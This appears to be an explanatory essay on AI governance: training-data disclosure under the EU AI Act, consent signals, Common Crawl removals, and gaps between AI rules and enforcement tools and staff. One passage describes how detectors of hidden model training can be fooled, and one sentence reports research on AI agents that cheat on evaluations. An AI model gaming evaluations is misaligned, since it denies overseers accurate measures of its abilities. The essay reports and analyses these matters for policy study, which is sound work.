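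Researchers who depend on open data worry instead about losing access to it. *Consent in Crisis* warns that websites trying to keep out commercial AI often block every crawler, including those of archives that scholars in many fields use. Common Crawl told a UK government consultation that opt-outs should bind whoever trains on the data, not the archive that collects it. *Consent in Crisis* proposes a signal based on use, so that a site could refuse commercial training and still admit researchers. This is a good solution if people can agree on such a signal.

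Digital Content Next, a trade body for US publishers, wrote to Common Crawl that "copyright law is not an opt-out regime", according to Tobitt (2026), in *US publishers tell Common Crawl to stop scraping and delete archive*. On this view, a better opt-out would not resolve the publishers' objection, because Common Crawl should have asked permission before scraping their work.

The strongest criticism comes from people who favour transparency. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes documentation about a dataset from access to it. A novelist who wants to know whether a model was trained on her book needs a way to query the dataset. A summary that mentions "books" doesn't help her, however carefully the developer fills it in. Outsiders also can't check the summary by testing the model, because a model may have trained on a text without ever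 reproducing it. The position paper asks for verifiable metadata, but the methods it suggests, such as Wikipedia-style editing and confirmation by creators, suit public datasets much better than secret ones.

### Would developers adopt a standard and obey it?

The closest thing to a test of a single standard is the EU's AI Act, which requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content on a common template. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) requires them to list the main datasets, the crawlers used and the domains that supplied the most scraped content. Most companies must list the top 10% of domains, but smaller firms may list the top 5% or the top 1,000. To protect trade secrets, the template doesn't require providers to list individual works or the exact mix of sources.

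The EU duty to publish a summary of training content took effect for new general-purpose AI models in August 2025, but the Commission couldn't impose fines until a year later. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) reports an exhaustive search that found five summaries by 12 January 2026, none from a major provider. *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* (Tech Policy Press, March 2026) named OpenAI, Google and xAI among those that had not complied.

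Then fines became possible, at up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. That week, the AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin had assessed 39 public summaries and counted 20 still missing (*Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing*, 2026). By December the lab had found 80 summaries, and its *GPAI Training Transparency* listed 46 models that still seemed to need one, 14 of them Google's. Part of the increase comes from newly released models, but the timing suggests that companies responded to the penalty more than to the duty.

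The summaries lack detail. In August the lab reported that no provider had named the websites it crawled, although the template asks for them. Many listed Common Crawl without saying which of its dated versions they had used, so a publisher couldn't tell whether its pages were included. In December the lab graded OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta no higher than C+ for transparency and C for usefulness.

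Small or public projects such as Pleias, the Swiss AI Initiative and OpenLLM France got the best grades. This is some evidence against the fear that disclosure rules favour large firms, but it isn't conclusive, since the EU's form is only six pages long and developers who already work in the open have little to hide.

Shen and colleagues found that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had posted documentation under California's AB 2013, which covers topics such as data sources, licensing and personal information. But the law requires only high-level descriptions, so creators can't use them to determine whether a developer used a particular work.

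Consent signals have fared worse. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets many of the internet's technical standards, formed a group in January 2025 to let websites state how AI may use their content. It planned to finish by September but ran into trouble. IETF's *Enabling Publishers to Express Preferences for AI Crawlers* (2025) attributes this to participants' objections that AI is a technique, not a purpose, and that search engines use it throughout. Forbidding "AI" could therefore remove a site from search results.

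The group started again with categories based on purpose. By August 2026, the draft, *A Vocabulary For Expressing AI Usage Preferences* (Keller and Thomson, 2026), had only two, one for training generative models and one for search. Where signals conflict, the most restrictive one applies, as with the licenses in the 2023 audit. The draft has no category for non-commercial research, so it doesn't yet provide the signal that *Consent in Crisis* called for. It also states that it does not ensure that anyone follows the preferences. In November, the group still hadn't agreed on a standard and was polling members about another meeting in February 2027. A single standard for authenticity, consent, licensing and privacy looks unlikely soon, given how long the group has spent on two yes-or-no questions.

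### Removal requests and private deals

Longpre and colleagues cited Common Crawl as a library that honors removal requests, with the *New York Times* as an example. But in November 2025 *The Atlantic* found articles from the *Times* and from Danish publishers still in the archive after Common Crawl had agreed to remove them. PPC Land's *Common Crawl supplies paywalled content to AI companies despite publisher objections* relays *The Atlantic*'s finding that no content file appeared to have changed since 2016.

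Common Crawl's director denied misleading anyone. Skrenta (2025), in *Setting the Record Straight*, explained that the archive's files cannot be edited without breaking their integrity, so Common Crawl leaves the pages out of later crawls and hides them from its public search tools. Skrenta thus largely concedes the publishers' point, since a company that downloads the old files still gets the articles. However, Piracy Monitor's *Netherlands* reports that Common Crawl removed two million Dutch news articles on request, though it is unclear whether it deleted them from the files themselves.

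Even complete deletion from Common Crawl would leave copies in the datasets derived from it. The Danish Rights Alliance noted that Hugging Face users downloaded one such dataset, C4, almost 200,000 times in two months. These copies are the strongest practical reason to record lineage, because the records could identify every dataset to which a removal request applies, though the people holding those datasets would still have to act on the request.

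Publishers have meanwhile started using methods that don't depend on goodwill. In July 2025 Cloudflare, which carries traffic for about a fifth of all websites, began blocking AI crawlers by default for new customers and testing a way to charge them for access. Large publishers have signed contracts, including a *New York Times* deal with Amazon reportedly worth at least $20 million a year. A contract settles both provenance and payment, but only for publishers big enough to negotiate one, so personal blogs and small forums would still need a public standard.

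### Reception

*Nature Machine Intelligence* published the license audit in 2024, and NeurIPS published the second audit, *Consent in Crisis*, the same year. The position paper's effect on policy is hard to establish. Shen and colleagues credit academic advocacy with helping to bring about disclosure laws, but EU negotiators agreed on the AI Act in December 2023 and a California legislator introduced AB 2013 in January 2024, both before ICML accepted the paper. Both laws require some of the disclosure that Longpre and colleagues wanted, but in different formats, so a developer covered by both has to document the same data twice.

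## Whether AI rules outrun the tools and staff to enforce them

Many AI rules require evidence that a dataset is free of bias or that a model is safe, which is harder for a company to provide than a disclosure form filled in from its own records. Reuel and colleagues argue that governments have written such rules around technical tools that don't exist yet. They also argue that governments have too few technical experts to set priorities, turn them into precise duties and catch the companies that break them. In their view, a badly designed rule does harm. An approval scheme that can't distinguish safe models from dangerous ones still costs money, and large companies can afford it more easily than small ones.

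### Five documents from three governments

The evidence that tools are missing comes from a document review. Reuel and colleagues sorted the technical requirements in five policy documents into four groups (data, compute, models and output), then compared a few requirements from each group with the research literature.

The EU's AI Act, which received final approval in May 2024, is the most demanding of the five. It bans a few practices, such as harmful manipulation. High-risk systems, including those used in hiring and critical infrastructure, need formal assessments and detailed records. Chatbots and deepfakes require disclosure, and most other systems face almost no requirements. General-purpose models have separate rules. The EU presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations, and developers of such models must also evaluate them and report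 serious incidents.

The two US texts are the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights (2022), which was not binding, and Executive Order 14110 (October 2023), which required developers of the largest models to report to the federal government. The two Chinese texts regulate recommendation algorithms (2021) and deepfakes and other synthetic content (2022). The authors left out China's 2023 measures on generative AI for lack of space, an odd omission because those measures govern the chatbots that prompted much of the debate.

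The method can show that gaps exist but not how large they are, because nobody counted how many of each document's requirements are already feasible. Some of the quoted passages are also closer to hopes than to duties, such as the Blueprint's "You should be protected from unsafe or ineffective systems," which gives regulators nothing to enforce.

### Bias and privacy

The AI Act requires datasets for high-risk systems to have appropriate statistical properties and to be checked for possible bias. This assumes an agreed measure of fairness, but Reuel and colleagues found none.

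Suppose 100 people from each of two groups apply for jobs, and 50 in group A and 30 in group B are suitable. A perfectly accurate hiring tool selects 50 from A and 30 from B, so it fails a test that requires equal selection rates. To pass by selecting 40 from each group, it must reject ten suitable people from A and accept ten unsuitable people from B. Better software can't remove that conflict, so somebody has to decide which kind of fairness the law requires.

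Privacy is more of an engineering problem. The US order told agencies to use privacy-enhancing technologies where appropriate, but in 2024 people could extract personal details from language models with the right prompts, and no robust defence existed. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance*, the longer survey that followed the position paper, notes that a developer can find social security numbers in its own data by matching their pattern, but that such checks are much harder for an outsider who can't see the data.

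The EU's bias rule has not yet faced a real test, because the duties for high-risk systems won't apply before December 2027.

### Counting operations

A developer can estimate a model's training compute by multiplying its number of parameters by the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training text, then multiplying by six. A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 10 trillion tokens takes about 6 × 10^24 operations, which is under the EU threshold of 10^25, but doubling the training text would put it over. The US order set its reporting threshold at 10^26.

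A regulator has to trust the developer to report these numbers accurately. Reuel and colleagues wrote that there was no way to verify whether anyone was training a large model. They mentioned chips that limit or report their own computations as one proposed solution.

This gap has narrowed more clearly than the others. Training leaves physical traces because the chip works backwards through the model to correct its weights, which takes about twice as many operations as running the model forwards. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, used nine readings that Nvidia chips already provide, such as power draw and memory use, sampled once a second. Over 1,404 runs on nine types of chip, their classifier told training from other work with 98.2% accuracy. They then tried to fool it with 20 kinds of disguise, and accuracy on the hardest fell to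 between 43% and 87%.

Even a classifier that scores 98.2% can raise mostly false alarms when secret training is rare. This one wrongly flagged about 3% of the runs that weren't training, so if one run in a hundred at a data centre were secret training, roughly three out of four alarms would be false. An inspector could cope with that, but would need another way to check each alarm. The method also needs tamper-proof hardware wherever the suspect owns the machines, since an owner could otherwise falsify the readings.

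In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) clamped a probe to the power supply of an Nvidia H200 instead of relying on the chip's own readings. He recorded the chip doing permitted work and fitted a detector to those recordings to flag anything that looked different. The detector caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among permitted work, typically within three seconds, with one false alarm in 8.8 hours.

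The weak point is the reference recording of permitted work. Kimpson set the alarm level so that 5% of the reference recordings would exceed it. An operator who secretly trains for 5% of the reference session can therefore raise the alarm level into the range of signals that training produces. Adding 18 five-second stretches of training to 340 honest ones cut detection of one disguised run to zero, and no alarm revealed the fault. The experiment also used only one chip and a model with 168 million parameters, tiny by current standards.

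Probes on individual chips also give much more detail than a data centre's electricity bill. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that power use alone can't distinguish AI training from other work, such as climate simulation.

The EU's rule depends on the total number of operations used to train one model, which none of these detectors measures. A regulator would have to add up the operations of every chip involved, including any the developer had hidden. According to a paper summarised by MIRI, a research institute that favours an international agreement to restrict AI, under $4 billion of hardware could exceed 10^26 operations while split into clusters too small to trigger monitoring. A state or a large company could afford that. For now the EU relies on developers to report themselves.

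### Tests that may not measure the danger

Developers of models with systemic risk must evaluate them with standardised protocols that reflect the state of the art. In 2024, such protocols were often unavailable. Reuel and colleagues cite a review by Weidinger and colleagues that found no evaluations for many risks. Where evaluations did exist, it was often unclear whether they measured what they were supposed to. For example, a model might score well on a biology exam and still be of little help to someone trying to grow a virus.

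Governments now run many more evaluations, though the science behind them is still unsettled. The main US testing centre belongs to NIST, the federal standards agency. It began in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in 2025 and is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. According to Terrill (2026), in *What AI's rebrand to 'super intelligence' means for the Pentagon*, the latest name follows the federal government's decision to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", though some experts consider the new term more aspirational than accurate.

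NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* features research on AI agents that cheat on evaluations, which makes a good score harder to interpret. The centre is also drafting guidance on measuring uplift, the extra ability a person gains from using AI, and NIST is taking comments on the draft until 22 February 2027. The EU has been able to fine companies for inadequate evaluations since August 2026. A company contesting such a fine would have plenty of room to dispute what counts as adequate.

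### Recognising AI output

The US order called for standards for labelling and detecting synthetic content. By 2024 researchers had made good progress on watermarks, but AI-generated text, images and audio without watermarks were hard to identify.

The EU has largely avoided this problem by making companies mark what their systems generate. Systems already on the market had until 2 December 2026 to comply. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) reports that more than 180 organisations have signed a voluntary code on how to mark content. A cooperative company can do this with existing tools, but it does nothing about someone who uses a system that adds no marks, which is the harder case the position paper described.

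### Expertise in government

Regulators need experts even when the tools work. Reuel and colleagues illustrate this with the Boeing 737 MAX, two of which crashed, in 2018 and 2019, after software called MCAS forced their noses down. Engineers at the US aviation regulator had not fully understood what MCAS could do. It was put in a low-risk category and not examined more closely. AI regulators make a similar decision when they place a system in a risk tier.

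The Boeing example is apt, but it supports a wider conclusion than the one drawn from it. In a 2021 settlement, Boeing admitted that two employees had deceived the regulator about MCAS. Better engineers at the regulator might have noticed the deception, but a regulator also needs the power to demand information and punish companies that mislead it.

Governments can draw on outside expertise by leaving the details to standards bodies, as most AI laws do. Most of the people who write those standards come from industry. This works well when everyone wants the same thing, such as chargers that fit every phone. It is riskier when a standard determines a company's legal duties, because the company then helps decide how much the law will cost it. The authors want independent researchers and civil society to take part, but standards work is slow and universities seldom reward it.

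The paper cites a 2017 source for its figures that fewer than 1% of new AI PhDs in the US go into government and over 65% join companies. Stanford's 2024 AI Index put industry's share at about 71% in 2022, so companies have probably become more attractive to graduates. However, graduates' first jobs are a poor guide to whom governments can recruit, because governments can also hire people in mid-career. For example, the UK's AI Security Institute hired Geoffrey Irving from DeepMind.

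### Who managed to hire

The UK institute had about 250 staff by August 2025, around 90 of them technical. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* gives several reasons for its success in hiring: it can pay more than usual civil service rates, it accepts nearly all nationalities for many technical jobs, and it started with £100 million, more than twice the EU AI Office's €46.5 million. The AI Office, which enforces the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, hires only EU citizens, offered salaries of roughly $55,000 to $120,000 and took months to fill a post. At least two of its staff left for the UK institute in 2025.

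The EU has since made progress. By mid-2026 the AI Office employed more than 140 people, according to Pisonero Hernández in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. Over 40 of them worked in its safety unit, most with technical backgrounds. Fewer people enforce the rules. Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* counts 71 in the two units responsible and expects about 40 more posts in 2027, which would bring the total to about 111. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a recommendation of at least 160 by 2030 from the think tank Pour Demain, and adds that even fewer outside evaluators are qualified to assess the most advanced models.

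The US centre has been losing staff. Its director resigned in July 2026 after three months in the job (Stanciuc, 2026, *Head of America’s AI safety agency resigns after three months*). In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that three more senior officials would move to the White House. By November the centre still had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). Its officials had also been asked to report informally to a White House office, which raised concerns about the centre's independence.

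Lack of money is part of the problem. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimated that the centre had a budget of about $15 million in 2026 and needed $84 million. NIST plans to raise the centre's funding from $11 million to $28 million in the 2027 financial year, which would pay for little more than what the think tank calls a limited version of the centre.

These three cases support the claim that governments lack experts, but they don't trace the shortage to researchers, whom the position paper asks to advise governments, join them or help write standards. The UK found plenty of willing researchers once it offered reasonable pay and dropped most nationality requirements. The authors acknowledge that public salaries are low but leave the solution to others, although pay may be the most important part of the problem.

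The UK also had an easier task in one respect, because its institute studies models but doesn't enforce a law. The EU has strong legal powers but a small staff. The US centre lacks such powers and works through voluntary agreements with companies.

### Missing tools or missing will

Better tools won't help much if the main obstacle is political, as the fate of the US order suggests. The order's reporting duty needed no new technology, since companies could report their own training runs, but President Trump still revoked the order in January 2025.

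The Institute for Progress treats the shortage of expertise largely as a budget problem that Congress could fix. Lawfare raises a similar question about the EU, asking whether the AI Office will use its power to demand information routinely or only in exceptional cases. Some useful measures need no research. One is whistleblower protection, which a paper in MIRI's summary singles out, and the AI Office has already opened a secure channel for people who work at AI companies.

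The EU's delay of its high-risk rules is harder to classify.

| AI Act rules | Original start | Start after the 2026 amendment |
|---|---|---|
| Banned practices | February 2025 | Unchanged, with new bans from December 2026 |
| General-purpose models | August 2025, with fines from August 2026 | Unchanged |
| High-risk systems | August 2026 | December 2027 |
| High-risk systems within regulated products | August 2027 | August 2028 |

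When the Commission proposed the delay in November 2025, it said the technical standards companies needed to comply were not ready, which is almost exactly what Reuel and colleagues had warned about. But more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral, had publicly asked for a two-year pause that July, so the missing standards, though a real reason for the delay, may also have been a convenient one.

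The rules for general-purpose models help separate the two explanations. The EU kept to its timetable for them, although their technical basis was at least as weak because they depend on evaluations whose validity experts still dispute. Immature tools evidently don't force a government to wait, but they give it a respectable reason to do so when companies are pressing for delay.

Lawmakers can also write the rule first and let it create demand for the tool, which environmental lawyers call technology-forcing. The US Clean Air Act of 1970 ordered car makers to cut major pollutants by 90% within about five years, before they knew how. Catalytic converters became common on 1975 models, though the government had to postpone some deadlines. In AI, Rahman and Tajdari open their paper with the US order's threshold of 10^26 operations, more than a year after the order was revoked, so a rule can evidently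 stimulate research even after its repeal.

Waiting is also risky. Peter Barnett, in another of the papers that MIRI summarises, warns that governments may lose the ability to restrict AI effectively as chips spread and algorithms improve. The position paper doesn't ask governments to wait, but a company that wants delay could easily quote it. Governments should write early rules that rely on what companies can already do, such as keeping records and reporting incidents, and add the harder measurements as they become reliable.

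Another criticism is that technical language hides political choices. In *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance*, Reuel and colleagues cite Lindgren and Dignum (2023), Angel and Boyd (2024) and other critics of techno-solutionism, the habit of treating social problems as engineering problems. The paper lists a lack of democratic oversight among the dangers, explicitly rejects techno-solutionist approaches, and says that governing AI involves decisions about values.

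The criticism still applies to part of their list. They describe the lack of an agreed definition of fairness as a gap between policy and research, but the hiring example suggests that it is mainly a gap in the law. The criticism applies much less to compute, because whether a chip is training a model is a question of fact. The 10^25 threshold is a political choice, but a regulator can still check whether a company has crossed it.

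### From position paper to research field

*Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2025) set out the research agenda promised in the position paper. The survey groups open questions by six abilities that governance needs: assessing systems, gaining access to them, verifying claims, securing models and hardware, turning goals into requirements, and monitoring the industry. It also sorts them by whether they concern data, compute, models or deployment. One question is whether anyone can reliably tell if a chip is training a model, running a finished one or doing something unrelated to AI. The detectors of 2026 are direct attempts to answer it.

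The survey is more cautious than the position paper. It does not judge whether the policies behind its questions are desirable or claim that the tools are feasible, and it warns that hardware monitoring could also be used to spy on legitimate users.

Reuel, Soder and Bucknall were among the organisers of the first ICML workshop on technical AI governance, held in July 2025 (Bucknall, Soder and colleagues, 2025, *Workshop on Technical AI Governance*). Another organiser, Carlos Mougan, is listed as a member of the EU AI Office in the programme of a later workshop at EurIPS (2025), the kind of move into government that the position paper recommends. Soder and Wei proposed the 2026 edition in *Second Workshop on Technical AI Governance Research*, partly because the field still had no regular venue of its own.

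The position paper's influence on policy is harder to establish. It suggested that researchers could contribute part-time by serving on the EU's scientific panel, which now has 60 independent experts to support enforcement. But the AI Act had already provided for the panel, so the paper at most encouraged people to apply.
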